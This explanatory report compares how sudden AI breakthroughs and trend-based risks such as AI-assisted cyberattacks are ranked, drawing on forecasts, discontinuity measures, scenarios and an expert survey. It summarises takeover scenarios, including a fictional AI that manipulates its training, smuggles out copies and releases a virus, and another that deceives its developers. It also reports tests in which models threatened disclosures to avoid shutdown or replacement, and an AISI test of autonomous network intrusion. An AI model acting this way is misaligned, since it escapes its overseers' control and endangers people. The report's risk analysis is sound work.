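# Ranking unlikely, sudden AI breakthroughs against risks that follow from current trends

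## The question and the terms it uses

Research on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) covers possible harms ranging from fraud and cyberattacks to the loss of human control over machines more capable than people. Nobody can work on all of them at once, so researchers, charities and governments have to rank them. Analysts often disagree about where to rank a sudden, unforeseen leap in AI ability. Some put it near the bottom because they think it is improbable and, like an asteroid strike, impossible to prepare for. Others think it deserves serious effort even if it is improbable.

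Suppose a team of five has two years of funding and can take on one project. It could help hospitals and city governments prepare for AI-assisted cyberattacks by criminals, or it could prepare for a method nobody has discovered yet that would take AI from unimpressive to far beyond human ability within weeks.

The team can already see the first danger growing. In *Yoshua Bengio*, an early 2026 Transformer interview, the computer scientist said that AI's usefulness to hackers had increased far faster than anyone's ability to detect and block such use. His example was a late 2025 campaign in which a group allegedly sponsored by the Chinese state used Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code. The team's work is also easy to picture. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, points out in *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) that many hospitals and city halls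 cannot afford full-time security staff to install patches and set systems up properly, and that AI agents could do much of this around the clock. Barak expects AI to help defenders more than attackers in the end, though attackers may adopt it first, and the team would try to protect hospitals during that early period.

The team has only descriptions of the second danger. Steven Byrnes gives one of the most detailed in *Foom & Doom 1*, an essay from June 2025. Byrnes expects someone to find a new kind of AI that works more like the human brain than today's language models do. Once it did anything impressive at all, perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of further work would bring it to superintelligence, meaning that it would figure things out much better and faster than people in essentially every domain. Training it might take something like one consumer gaming graphics card, so there would be no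 giant data centre for a government to monitor. Byrnes acknowledges that most AI safety researchers consider such a scenario extraordinarily unlikely or already refuted. It is also much harder to say what a team working on this danger would do on its first day.

In August 2019 Ernest Davis, a computer science professor at New York University, discussed how to rank these risks with a research group in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Ernie Davis*. Davis called work on the risks of advanced AI "very low priority" compared with cybercrime, cyberterrorism and insecure internet-connected devices. He put the chance that autonomous AI becomes one of humanity's major problems within two hundred years at less than one in a hundred. That estimate covers both gradual and sudden arrival, so the chance of a major problem from sudden arrival alone could be no higher.

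### Sudden breakthroughs and trend-based risks

A sudden breakthrough is a large advance in general AI ability that extrapolation from earlier progress would not have predicted. Byrnes's undiscovered method would be one. A program that abruptly mastered a single board game would not, because the advance has to be general. Nor is speed enough. If some ability has doubled every few months for years and then doubles again, the result may startle people, but anyone who had drawn the curve would have expected it. (How to measure a departure from the curve is a question in its own right.)

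*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) makes a similar distinction. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most mental work. The paper assumes that general ability will grow fairly smoothly relative to computation, research effort and data, but not necessarily relative to calendar time. If AI systems began doing AI research and total research effort rose sharply, AI could advance a great deal in one year without contradicting this assumption.

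A trend-based risk is one that analysts expect to grow out of developments that are already visible and can be roughly extrapolated, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks. In a survey that MIT Sloan summarised in 2026, weapons and cyberattacks were among the five risks that 272 international AI experts judged most likely to produce the most severe harms over the next five years.

The trends come from what researchers call the current paradigm, in which companies train large neural networks with more computation, more data and better algorithms. As of December 2026, the best of these systems often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Earlier in the year, an OpenAI model refuted the planar unit-distance conjecture, an 80-year-old problem in geometry. Forecasters extrapolate trends such as the length of tasks AI can complete and how much it helps hackers.

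Extrapolating current trends can lead to a forecast of very powerful AI. In *My AI Opinions*, the writer Scott Alexander starts from the measurements of METR, an organisation that tracks how long a task AI systems can handle, and extends the exponential growth until it passes human level. Alexander estimates a 50% chance of AGI by 2034. So a person can expect AI to overtake humans within a decade and still rank a sudden breakthrough low, because they think the change will be visible years ahead. The disagreement is about whether such a change would come as a surprise, which a forecast of very powerful AI does not settle.

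### Random catastrophes and wildcards

A random catastrophe is a disaster that does not result from human choices and whose timing people treat as chance. The standard example is an asteroid impact. The economist Daron Acemoglu, writing in the Khaleej Times in 2021, described an asteroid about ten kilometres across that hit the Earth at more than 60,000 kilometres per hour and killed everything within 1,000 kilometres. He calls a repeat of this a natural existential risk, meaning one that could end or nearly end the human species, and contrasts it with the existential risks that people create.

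Analysts often express such a danger as a chance per year. Freitas Groff (2023) does so in *AI Reference Classes* for both extinction by asteroid and a major AI-related disaster. Using yearly chances makes the two numbers comparable but doesn't establish whether the causes are alike.

"Wildcard" is a looser word. It means a possible event that people judge unlikely, that is hard to foresee in detail, and that would have very large consequences. Futures studies, the field that examines possible and preferable futures, borrowed the term from card games, where a wild card turns up rarely and unexpectedly and can change who wins. The Copenhagen Institute for Futures Studies and two partner organisations defined the term in 1992, and it later spread through John Petersen's book *Out of the Blue*.

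An unlikely event can still be foreseen. Bengston (2023), in *Wild Cards in Natural Resource Planning*, sorts wild cards by how detectable they are in advance. COVID-19 was "in plain sight" because epidemiologists had warned of a pandemic for years, though they could not say when it would come. The attack on Pearl Harbor was "on the horizon" because analysts would have had to pick out its weak signals from thousands of others. Events "over the horizon" are those that even the most imaginative forecaster would miss. An asteroid impact is both a wild card and a random catastrophe, but the 2008 financial crisis, which Bengston also counts as a wild card, was not random because it grew out of decisions by banks, borrowers and regulators.

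The difference matters because some definitions of "wild card" include a claim about control. In *Wild Cards* (2001), a text adapted from his book, Petersen defines such events as partly a matter of being "beyond the control of any single institution, group or individual". Bengston has no such requirement, and allows that a wild card may result from something planned, such as a major innovation from a research programme. Calling an AI breakthrough a wild card in Petersen's sense therefore implies that no single team can control it, while Bengston's sense leaves that open.

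### Stakes, tractability, neglectedness and expected value

This report uses four more terms to compare risks. The stakes are how much would be lost if the event happened. A cyberattack that shuts a hospital for a week delays operations and may lead to deaths, while a hostile superintelligence might kill everyone.

Tractability is how far a certain amount of added effort reduces the expected loss. Low tractability can count against working on even a large problem, such as ageing. In *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good, attributes almost two thirds of the world's ill health to ageing in some way. But many scientists believe the causes of ageing are very hard to do anything about, and 80,000 Hours considers that a major reason against working on them now.

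Neglectedness is how little effort a problem already receives. 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* estimates that only a few thousand people work on the most important challenges from AI, far fewer than work on climate change. Neglectedness matters because the first people to work on a problem usually take the easiest opportunities. According to 80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on*, if two problems are similar in size and one gets ten times the resources, progress on it will be roughly ten times harder. The same guide warns that people rarely prepare for novel disasters and tend to buy earthquake insurance after an earthquake.

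These quantities fit together by multiplication. The 80,000 Hours framework splits the good that one more worker does into three factors:

$$\frac{\text{good done}}{\text{extra worker}}=\frac{\text{good done}}{\text{share of problem solved}}\times\frac{\text{share of problem solved}}{\text{\% increase in effort}}\times\frac{\text{\% increase in effort}}{\text{extra worker}}$$

Multiplying the three factors gives the right quantity because the intermediate terms cancel. The first factor is the scale of the problem. The second is tractability, which 80,000 Hours calls solvability and measures as the fraction of the problem that doubling the effort would solve. The third is neglectedness. One recruit increases a field of ten people by 10% and a field of ten thousand by 0.01%.

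Unlike an existing disease, a risk may never cause harm. The first factor, scale, is therefore the expected loss when the problem is a risk. Expected loss is the probability of the event multiplied by the stakes, so a 1 in 100 chance of losing 10,000 lives is an expected loss of 100 lives.

An option's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (Briggs 2014) describes the version that philosophers and economists use for choosing between actions, which averages how preferable each outcome is, weighted by its probability. Under this rule, a project with a 10% chance of solving a whole problem has the same expected value as one that is certain to solve a tenth of it. 80,000 Hours uses the rule as a good approximation but acknowledges that someone averse to risk might not value the two projects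 equally.

### The argument for a low ranking

With these terms the case for putting sudden breakthroughs low on the list runs as follows.

1. A sudden breakthrough in AI is improbable.
2. Like a random catastrophe, it would come without usable warning and whatever anyone did.
3. So nobody can do anything useful about it beforehand.
4. Effort therefore achieves more when it goes to other risks.

The first premise concerns the event's probability, and a lower probability means a lower expected loss. The second premise combines two claims, that there would be no usable warning and that human action makes no difference to whether the event happens. Either claim can be true without the other. A hurricane gives days of warning but nobody can stop it, and a good lock makes a burglary less likely even though burglars give no warning.

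Step 3 is about tractability. In its strict form, added effort does not reduce the expected loss at all. If that is true, the product in the 80,000 Hours formula is zero, however large the stakes and however few people are working on the problem. The team of five should then choose the hospitals even if it thinks a breakthrough is quite likely. If step 3 holds only in a weaker form (preparation helps a little, say), then step 4 requires comparing the two projects on stakes and neglectedness as well as tractability.

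People accept the premises in different combinations. Byrnes rejects the first. Byrnes expects very little warning and has almost no hope of regulating researchers who play with small experimental models, but still wants technical safety work done well ahead of time, and so rejects step 3. The DeepMind researchers adopt something close to the first premise as a working assumption. They infer that their safety methods need not hold up against arbitrarily capable AI, because they can test and correct those methods as AI becomes more capable. This inference does not require a breakthrough to resemble an asteroid.

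Davis's position is different again. Long (2019), who conducted the interview for AI Impacts, introduced it as scepticism that the risks are "substantial and tractable enough to merit dedicated work", a phrase that combines doubts about size and tractability. But in the interview, Davis says that it is not really all that difficult to design an AI that people can turn off. On that view, dedicated research adds little because ordinary careful engineering will be enough. This leads to the same low ranking as thinking the problem hopeless, but for nearly the opposite reason.

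Some people skip steps 2 and 3. They hold that a probability this small may simply be ignored, as most people ignore the chance of being hit by a meteorite on the way to work. In expected-value terms, they round the probability down to zero, so the stakes no longer matter. This argument requires no claim about warning or about what preparation could achieve, but it does require an estimate of the probability and a threshold below which probabilities can be ignored. The word "improbable" in the first premise provides neither. Whether a probability falls below the threshold also depends on the period it covers. Davis's "less than one in a hundred" over two hundred years, spread evenly, is less than about 1 in 20,000 per year.

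## What makes a breakthrough sudden

People use "sudden breakthrough" for several events that differ a lot in likelihood, so a figure such as 1 in 20,000 per year is unclear unless the event is defined. One difference is how far ahead of the trend an advance has to be.

### Measuring a jump

To measure a discontinuity, AI Impacts (2019) works out how many years the earlier trend would have needed to produce the same progress, then subtracts the years that really passed:

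$$\text{discontinuity}=\frac{\text{progress since the last data point}}{\text{past progress per year}}-\text{years since the last data point}$$

Suppose AI's best score on a test has risen by 10 points a year, then rises by 60 points in a single year. That is six years of progress at the old rate, so the score is now five years ahead of trend. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity "substantial" if it is at least ten years ahead of trend and "large" if it is at least a hundred, so the score would have had to rise by 110 points that year to count as substantial. Computer chess had a jump similar to the 60-point rise in this example in 2007, when ratings moved a bit over five years ahead of their earlier trend, according to AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*.

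Because of the subtraction, a rise that only catches up with the earlier trend does not count as a discontinuity. If the score stayed flat for five years and then rose by 60 points in the sixth, the discontinuity would be zero, even though the rise would startle anyone who had watched the flat years.

Whether an advance counts as sudden also depends on the curve fitted to the earlier data. Suppose a score goes 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 in successive years and then reaches 32. Measured against a straight line with the average earlier rise of 3.75 points a year, the new score is more than three years ahead, but it continues the yearly doubling with no discontinuity. AI Impacts lets researchers choose the curve by judgement and revise it as new points come in. It calls a discontinuity "robust" only if a researcher judged it a clear departure from an established trend, because a new point that misses a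 line through sparse or noisy data is not very surprising.

The choice of metric can matter even more. In late 2026 OpenAI published the perplexity of its models, which is roughly how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, measured after the first and largest stage of training. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 barely differ on this measure although almost three years separate them, and that a huge leap follows between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2. The models did improve during the flat years, but nearly all of that progress came from later stages of training, which this measure leaves out. So the same three years look like stagnation on one graph and would look like steady progress on another. (The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the perplexity graph is itself an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz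 doubts it but does not rule it out.)

### Four things people call sudden

An AI's abilities depend on the computation, data and research effort that go into building it. People sometimes call an advance sudden when ability rises far more than the added inputs would lead anyone to expect. Byrnes predicts an extreme case in *Foom & Doom 1*, where a future kind of AI could found and run a billion-dollar company after training with a thousandth of the computation that developers used for language models in 2022.

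Progress can also be fast in calendar time while staying smooth relative to inputs, as the DeepMind researchers allow. Something like this may already be happening. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) discusses METR's estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would be unsurprising. METR attributes perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI.

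Under AI Impacts' formula, a year at double speed leaves the company only one year ahead of trend, because it contains two years of progress at the old rate. To get ten years ahead in one year, the company would have to move at eleven times the old speed. AI Impacts says that a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research would not strictly be a discontinuity, because each step is only a little faster than the one before, though it could look much like one to the people living through it. Such a loop can still surprise forecasters. Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of anyone in Lifland's group, had given a 50% chance that AI able to replace a company's human AI researchers would arrive before 2029. After METR's estimate, all of the forecasters thought it would probably arrive in 2027.

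Other jumps occur on one narrow task, such as the jump in chess ratings in 2007. How much a narrow jump matters depends partly on whether anyone had already been trying to improve on that task, because the first serious attempt may produce a large jump without showing much about AI in general. For example, some people regard AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned several board games by playing against itself, as a discontinuity in how well one system can play many games. AI Impacts asks in reply whether anyone had cared enough about that metric to work on it.

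Finally, a steady trend can affect society suddenly when it crosses a threshold. AI Impacts gives the example of self-driving cars, which need a set of skills before anyone lets them on the road. By the time the weakest of those skills is good enough, the cars may be far better than people at noticing bicycles. Cyclists would then become much safer soon after the cars became common, even though the software's ability to spot bicycles had improved gradually for years beforehand.

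Progress clearly fits the definition of a sudden breakthrough only if it is a large jump relative to inputs and concerns general ability. Fast progress in calendar time is a borderline case. A forecaster could have seen it coming by extrapolating research effort and expecting AI to add to it, but not by extending last year's pace. The distinction affects how reassuring history is. AI Impacts found that large discontinuities in technology are rare, but that finding need not reassure someone who fears that a steady trend will cross a dangerous threshold.

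### The scenarios people have in mind

The best-known story of a sudden breakthrough is a local intelligence explosion, nicknamed "foom". A small team, with tiny resources by world standards, has one AI system. The team discovers a major improvement to the system's design and soon uses the improved system to discover several more. (In a variant, the system's abilities grow out of all proportion once it passes some critical size.) Meanwhile, other AI teams improve much less. Within hours or months, the system is better than the rest of the world combined at some decisive task, such as taking resources from others or improving itself, and can then take over.

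A breakthrough is "local" only if one small team leaves everyone else behind, which is a demanding condition. Machines could soon become much more intelligent than people and speed up the whole economy without that happening.

Byrnes also expects a small team to make a sudden breakthrough, but he thinks this scenario does not require AI that improves itself. Today's language models gain most of their power by imitating human text, which gives them useful abilities quickly, but human knowledge then limits how far they can go. Brain-like AI would have to learn from scratch, as AlphaZero did. Getting a system like AlphaZero to the level of a skilled human player takes a lot of effort, but getting it far beyond that level takes very little more. Byrnes expects the same of brain-like AI because, as far as he can see, anything that could keep it from reaching superintelligence would already have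 kept it from doing impressive intellectual work at all. On this view, AI may well end up improving itself, but the controversial part of the scenario will already have happened by the time it is good enough at research to do so.

Byrnes estimates that the time between "seemingly irrelevant" AI and superintelligence is zero to two years. At the low end, a single training run might pass through both stages in the same week. The world would then look much like today's, because the developers would probably still be testing the system before putting it to work.

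The usual graphs of AI progress would therefore be of little help. Most of them, including those from AI Impacts, show only the best result at each date. A new method that performs worse than existing language models would not appear on such a graph until it overtook them, however fast it was improving.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares tell another story of a sudden breakthrough in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Boaz Barak summarises it in *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* and compares it with AI 2027, a 2025 scenario by Kokotajlo and others. In the book, an AI called Sable comes to want to escape and take over, manipulates its training to strengthen that desire, and smuggles out copies of itself. It then releases a virus so that people desperate for a cure will give it computing power and access to laboratories and machinery. It uses these to make itself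 even more intelligent, and its robots or nanotechnology eventually leave the Earth uninhabitable for humans.

AI 2027 describes a series of AI systems, each of which helps build the next and align it (get it to act as its developers intend). Each system is more capable than the last and possibly less trustworthy. Eventually Agent 4, which is badly misaligned, deceives its developers and makes Agent 5 worse. Barak finds this much more realistic than Sable because it depends less on a sudden jump in ability and more on a chain of improving systems inside believable companies and security agencies. He does not rule out the AI 2027 scenario, but he thinks it has become less likely and expects people would see warning signs along the way.

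AI 2027 is still very fast, going from AI that can do all of a company's programming to superintelligence in one year, as Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) describe it in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. It differs from Byrnes's account in the amount of work involved. Byrnes puts his own scenario at 30 person-years at most, and he reads AI 2027 as needing millions, with AI supplying most of the labour. The fast year in AI 2027 therefore results from an enormous increase in research effort, whereas Byrnes expects progress to jump relative to the effort put in.

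AI 2027 is also much easier to check than Byrnes's forecast. Because it lists intermediate steps, Lifland and Kokotajlo could compare its predictions for 2025 with what happened. They found that progress on measurable quantities was running at roughly 65% of the predicted pace, and a preliminary update in July 2026 raised this to about 75%. Byrnes predicts no such visible steps. Both he and someone who thinks he is wrong would expect years in which brain-like AI makes no progress, so those years are weak evidence either way. His claim that language models will never reach superintelligence is easier to test, and he thinks the answer will come quite soon.

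### Decisive and accumulative risks

Both Sable and AI 2027 end in an AI takeover. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh uses the term "decisive risk" for this sort of danger, where an abrupt event does the damage more or less at once, and contrasts it with accumulative risks. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) summarises the accumulative scenario that Kasirzadeh published in 2025. In that scenario, AI makes manipulation, cyberattacks and surveillance easier, unsettles the economy, and erodes trust and rights. Each of these harms is survivable, but together they weaken economic and political systems until a society can no longer absorb shocks, and a series of failures then causes it to collapse permanently.

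Whether AI causes harm through a decisive catastrophe or slowly is a separate question from whether its abilities advance suddenly or gradually. AI 2027 ends in a decisive catastrophe that grows out of a chain of gradual improvements. A sudden breakthrough could also do its damage slowly. For example, a company might find a radically better method and sell it everywhere, leading to twenty years of lost jobs and weakening institutions. Someone who ranks sudden breakthroughs low therefore has no particular reason to rank decisive risks low.

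Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues that accumulative risks would not develop smoothly. He criticises Kasirzadeh's scenario and a similar one by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, in which people gradually lose influence over the economy, culture and government as AI takes over their roles. Both scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse. Jedlička objects that they leave out negative feedback, meaning reactions that slow or reverse a trend, and with it people's ability to organise and fight over what is happening to them.

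He thinks history makes that unlikely. English textile workers, the Luddites, smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023 American screenwriters went on strike partly over AI. Such reactions can send AI development in different directions. A government might restrict AI, a movement might sabotage it, and groups that depend on it for their living might fight to protect it. Jedlička calls it a "social singularity" when society changes abruptly because people expect superintelligent AI, possibly well before anyone builds it. Similarly, a sound bank can fail because its customers expect it to and withdraw their money. Expecting superintelligent AI could also prevent it, if alarmed people stopped its development.

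This seems right as an argument against smoothness. It gives less reason to think that resistance will keep people safe, and Jedlička does not claim that it will. He concedes that the direct impact of machine-breaking was often short-lived, and that events might follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before any revolt. His paper also gives no way to judge when a reaction would be strong enough to change the course of AI. Still, his argument means that extrapolation can fail for trend-based risks as well. An analyst could predict AI's abilities correctly for ten years and still be surprised by a strike, a ban or a revolution.

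### A hard case: the Zero Energy network

In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, published a result that looks like a jump. It had built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, its hardest yet, to test whether AI could break in without help. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while the newer GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* counts 11 completed runs for GPT-6 Astra and 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

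The task was to take control of the part of the network where the fictional company keeps its research. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026), the models started with a connection to the network but no passwords, and AISI gave them only the objective. AISI had deliberately planted a way in for its earlier tests but did not for this one, so the models had to find their own.

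The result surprised AISI, which built the test. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would succeed. *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”*, from the Romanian news site CursDeGuvernare, adds that AISI had been raising its forecasts all year and that progress still exceeded them. The result was sudden if "sudden" means only that expert forecasters did not expect it. But when forecasters repeatedly have to revise upwards, they may also be underestimating a trend that is accelerating.

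A modest improvement in ability can take a model from never passing a pass-or-fail test to always passing it. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, the same number as an earlier AISI test called The Last Ones, and a model must get every step right. If it succeeds at each step 90% of the time, it completes the whole attack in about 3% of attempts ($0.9^{32}\approx0.03$). At 95% per step it completes 19%, and at 99% it completes 72%. Someone who saw only whether the attack worked would conclude that the model had gone from hopeless to good, even though each step had become only slightly more reliable. Real models can retry failed steps, so the numbers would differ, but any long task scored only as pass or fail tends to exaggerate improvement in this way.

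Tests with graded scores are more informative here. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, compares GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra on hacking challenges at four levels of difficulty. Success rose from 14% to 63% on the easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on the medium ones and from 17% to 39% on the hard ones. Neither model solved any at the top level. On a separate test of complete attacks, the average rose from 27% to 59%. The older model already had some success, and the newer one roughly doubled it on most of these measures, with a much bigger gain on the easy challenges. That is a large improvement between two models, but much smaller than the change from zero to everything on Zero Energy.

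The best evidence for a real jump is how the two Astra models approached the task. They formed hypotheses about the network, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. Help Net Security reports that AISI had not seen this behaviour on any of its earlier simulated networks, and AISI takes it as a sign of stronger independent problem-solving. But a model that can follow a planted route has less need to do original research, so part of the difference may come from the tests. It would help to know whether GPT-5.6 Sol attempted such research on Zero Energy and failed, or never tried.

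Several features of the test made it easier than breaking into a real company. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no human defenders were watching, and a setup mistake let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to break into. These are good reasons to doubt that the models could do the same to a well-protected organisation. They matter less for comparing the models, because if GPT-5.6 Sol faced the same weakened network, the mistake cannot explain why it failed.

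AI Impacts' formula cannot settle the question because there is no earlier rate of progress to divide by. The score on Zero Energy went from zero to close to 100%. AI Impacts excludes metrics that start from zero for this reason, since the first scooter ever made would otherwise count as infinitely many years of progress in scooters. Irregular's graded scores have a similar problem because they come from two models, which is enough to show a difference but not how large a difference the trend would have predicted.

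With better data, researchers could tell the two explanations apart. The most useful would be a record of how far each model got into Zero Energy, going back several models before GPT-5.6 Sol. If those models had been getting steadily deeper into the network, and GPT-5.6 Sol had usually failed near the end, then GPT-6 Astra crossed a threshold that was already close. If they had all got stuck at the start, a jump is more plausible. Cost is another graded measure. The median successful run cost $429 for GPT-6 Astra and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and researchers could look for a budget, perhaps a very large one, at which GPT-5.6 Sol succeeds too. To find a jump relative to inputs, they would also need to know how much computation and research went into each model. According to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), AISI plans to test other companies' models.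 If those also pass within a few months, a discovery peculiar to OpenAI becomes a less likely explanation.

For now, the evidence fits a large gain in ability that took two models past a high threshold. It is unknown whether the gain was ahead of trend, or by how many years. The gain is also in one field, so even a clear discontinuity would not by itself be a sudden breakthrough in general ability. Companies have to protect their networks before the question is settled, and Engadget reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre has advised them to treat any analysis of their cyber risks from 2025 or earlier as out of date.

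## How analysts rank AI risks

Governments, companies and funders have to decide what to prepare for well before researchers agree whether a result like the one on Zero Energy was a jump. Some go by judgement and others follow a written method. Sudden breakthroughs rank near the top under some methods, near the bottom under others, and in a few cases are not ranked at all.

To compare the ranking methods, take the opening example, in which a small laboratory finds a new technique and within weeks has AI far beyond human ability. Suppose this has a 0.4% chance (1 in 250) of happening in the next five years and could kill millions of people, or everyone. The 0.4% is arbitrary, chosen to be small but not tiny.

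### Rankings by judgement

Ernest Davis told AI Impacts that he would put fake news, autonomous weapons and hackers taking control of internet-connected cars ahead of work on advanced AI, which he gave very low priority. He considered fake news the most urgent of these problems in 2019, because nobody knew how to stop automated accounts from spreading it without infringing free speech. He thought that misuse by bad actors called for political action, and that AI that does the wrong thing because of bad design needed the kind of safety features engineers build into everything else.

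Davis would rank a sudden breakthrough last, partly because he thinks it improbable. He also rejects the idea that a sufficiently intelligent machine can do whatever it wants. He says that if a genius from 2019 turned up in a Neolithic village, the villagers could still kill him. Davis thinks any AI with roughly human intelligence would need common sense, and would therefore see no point in committing mass murder to fetch milk.

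The village example is weaker than it looks because the genius is alone and has one body, whereas an AI system could run as many copies on computers that people already depend on. In the interview, Robert Long raised a critic's reply that someone who travelled back in time with modern knowledge could gain a lot of power. Davis concedes that switching an AI off becomes a problem once it controls something like a power grid.

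His ranking also depended on when he expected powerful AI. In 2019 he would have been surprised to see AI reach human level in all areas within fifty years. He named some results that would change his mind, including startling progress towards understanding, such as a program that could read a simple story and answer questions about it. Language models now do this routinely, so at least his timeline needs revising.

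Another was evidence that some AI systems inherently pursue their own purposes, which Davis thought wildly unlikely. The evidence on that is mixed. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) cites tests set in fictional companies, where models from several developers threatened to reveal sensitive information to avoid replacement or shutdown. But Boaz Barak argues in *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* that today's models mostly fail by misunderstanding a task or pursuing it in the wrong way, rather than by secretly pursuing an unrelated goal. Neither point addresses Davis's claim that intelligence does not bring power, so he could shorten his timeline without changing his ranking.

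Long interviewed Davis as part of a larger project on people who were relatively optimistic about advanced AI. Several of the others were optimistic partly because they thought sudden jumps were unlikely. If AI improves gradually, developers can notice problems in weaker systems and fix them before stronger ones arrive. Someone who holds this view can rank a sudden leap low because it is improbable, but has no grounds for thinking it would turn out well. Davis thinks he has grounds to expect a good outcome even from a sudden leap.

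Barak sorts bad outcomes into several types. People might use AI to cause a catastrophe, AI might escape human control, a few people might seize power, or authoritarian countries might gain the advantage. He calls the remaining type a "hot mess", in which many problems combine and no single event or cause explains the disaster. He guesses that if the arrival of AGI goes badly, it will go this way. He compares it to the First World War, which no party intended to become a four-year global conflict.

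In one version, people blame AI for job losses and turn against it, which slows the building of data centres. Computing power becomes scarce, and companies reserve it for their most lucrative clients. Terrorists then use AI in an attack, and a panicked US government withdraws new models from general use. Work on the best systems continues in secret, and China starts its own secret programme. Eventually one side believes it has a large but temporary lead and is tempted to strike first.

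A sudden breakthrough, or just a rumour of one, could easily provide that last step. It is unclear whether to attribute the resulting war to a sudden breakthrough or to the hot mess, and any ranking by cause has this difficulty. Barak is also guessing which outcome is most likely if things go badly, rather than where extra effort would do the most good.

Barak uses a different rule for policy. He wants restrictions on AI to address "specific measurable risks" rather than hypothetical ones, partly because he fears that broad restrictions would concentrate power. Under this rule, a hypothetical sudden breakthrough would justify almost no restrictions today. He still supports measures that might help with such a breakthrough, including technical safety research, monitoring models throughout their training, and research on how to verify a pause in AI development.

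### A survey of 272 experts

The survey of 272 experts that MIT Sloan summarised provides a more systematic ranking. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Three rounds ran between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each risk.

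The survey covered 24 risks, from discrimination and loss of privacy to environmental harm and AI misalignment. For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity to show how bad they expected the harm to be over the next five years. The top level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm such as a global collapse of democracy.

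Experts estimated each risk's chance of causing a catastrophe under two scenarios. Under business as usual, governments and organisations add no new measures against AI risks. Under pragmatic mitigations, they make cost-effective efforts to reduce them. Experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe under business as usual, and gave all 24 at least a 5% chance even with mitigations. The table shows some of the highest results. Its last column is calculated from the other two and rounded to the nearest 5%.

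| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations | Proportional fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 45% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 45% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% | 40% |
| AI misalignment | about 17% | 9% | 45% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | 60% |

"Dangerous capabilities" are abilities such as deception and weapons design that could cause mass harm through misuse, misalignment or accident. "Competitive dynamics" means that companies or states race one another and release unsafe systems.

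There are reasons to treat these very high probabilities with caution. Losses of $100 billion are far easier to reach than a million deaths. Experts on a danger also tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do. Saeri and colleagues mention forecasting tournaments that estimated a 0.01% to 0.35% chance of catastrophe by 2030, though under stricter definitions, such as 800 million deaths.

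The order of the five risks with the highest average severity means little, because they all scored between 3.44 and 3.49 out of 5. The uncertainty ranges for the chance of catastrophe also overlap heavily, at 17% to 26% for dangerous capabilities and 12% to 25% for power centralisation.

Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that, given their design, the effect of mitigations cannot be read as a measure of tractability. The chance of catastrophe fell most for risks that started high. Experts may have thought those risks easier to reduce, or may have known of measures already under way, or the higher estimates may simply have had more room to fall. Comparing proportional falls removes some of this last effect, and competitive dynamics then stands out. But the scenario did not specify which measures people would take or what they would cost, and different experts may have imagined quite different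 policies. A 60% fall would look the same whether the measures were cheap or ruinously expensive.

The 24 risks don't include a separate entry for sudden breakthroughs. The researchers chose a five-year period partly to allow for "plausible step-changes" in what AI can do, so experts could take a leap into account when they rated dangerous capabilities or misalignment. The imagined leap therefore belongs to one of the highest-ranked categories, but nobody can tell how much it contributes. With a 0.4% chance of happening, it could account for at most 0.4 of the 21.5 percentage points for dangerous capabilities. The survey doesn't show whether experts worry about sudden leaps.

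*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) lists six risks, including both sudden and gradual loss of control. This comes close to listing a sudden breakthrough as a separate risk, but people could also lose control suddenly after years of steady progress, as they do in AI 2027.

### Sorting by urgency and consequence

The World Internet Conference, a China-based international organisation, proposes sorting situations by how urgent they are and how far-reaching their consequences could be, with a different response for each combination. The method does not factor in probability.

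| | Local consequences | Widespread consequences |
|---|---|---|
| **More urgent** | Respond quickly and contain the harm | Test and set up safeguards before deployment |
| **Less urgent** | Routine management and periodic review | Long-term monitoring and early adjustment |

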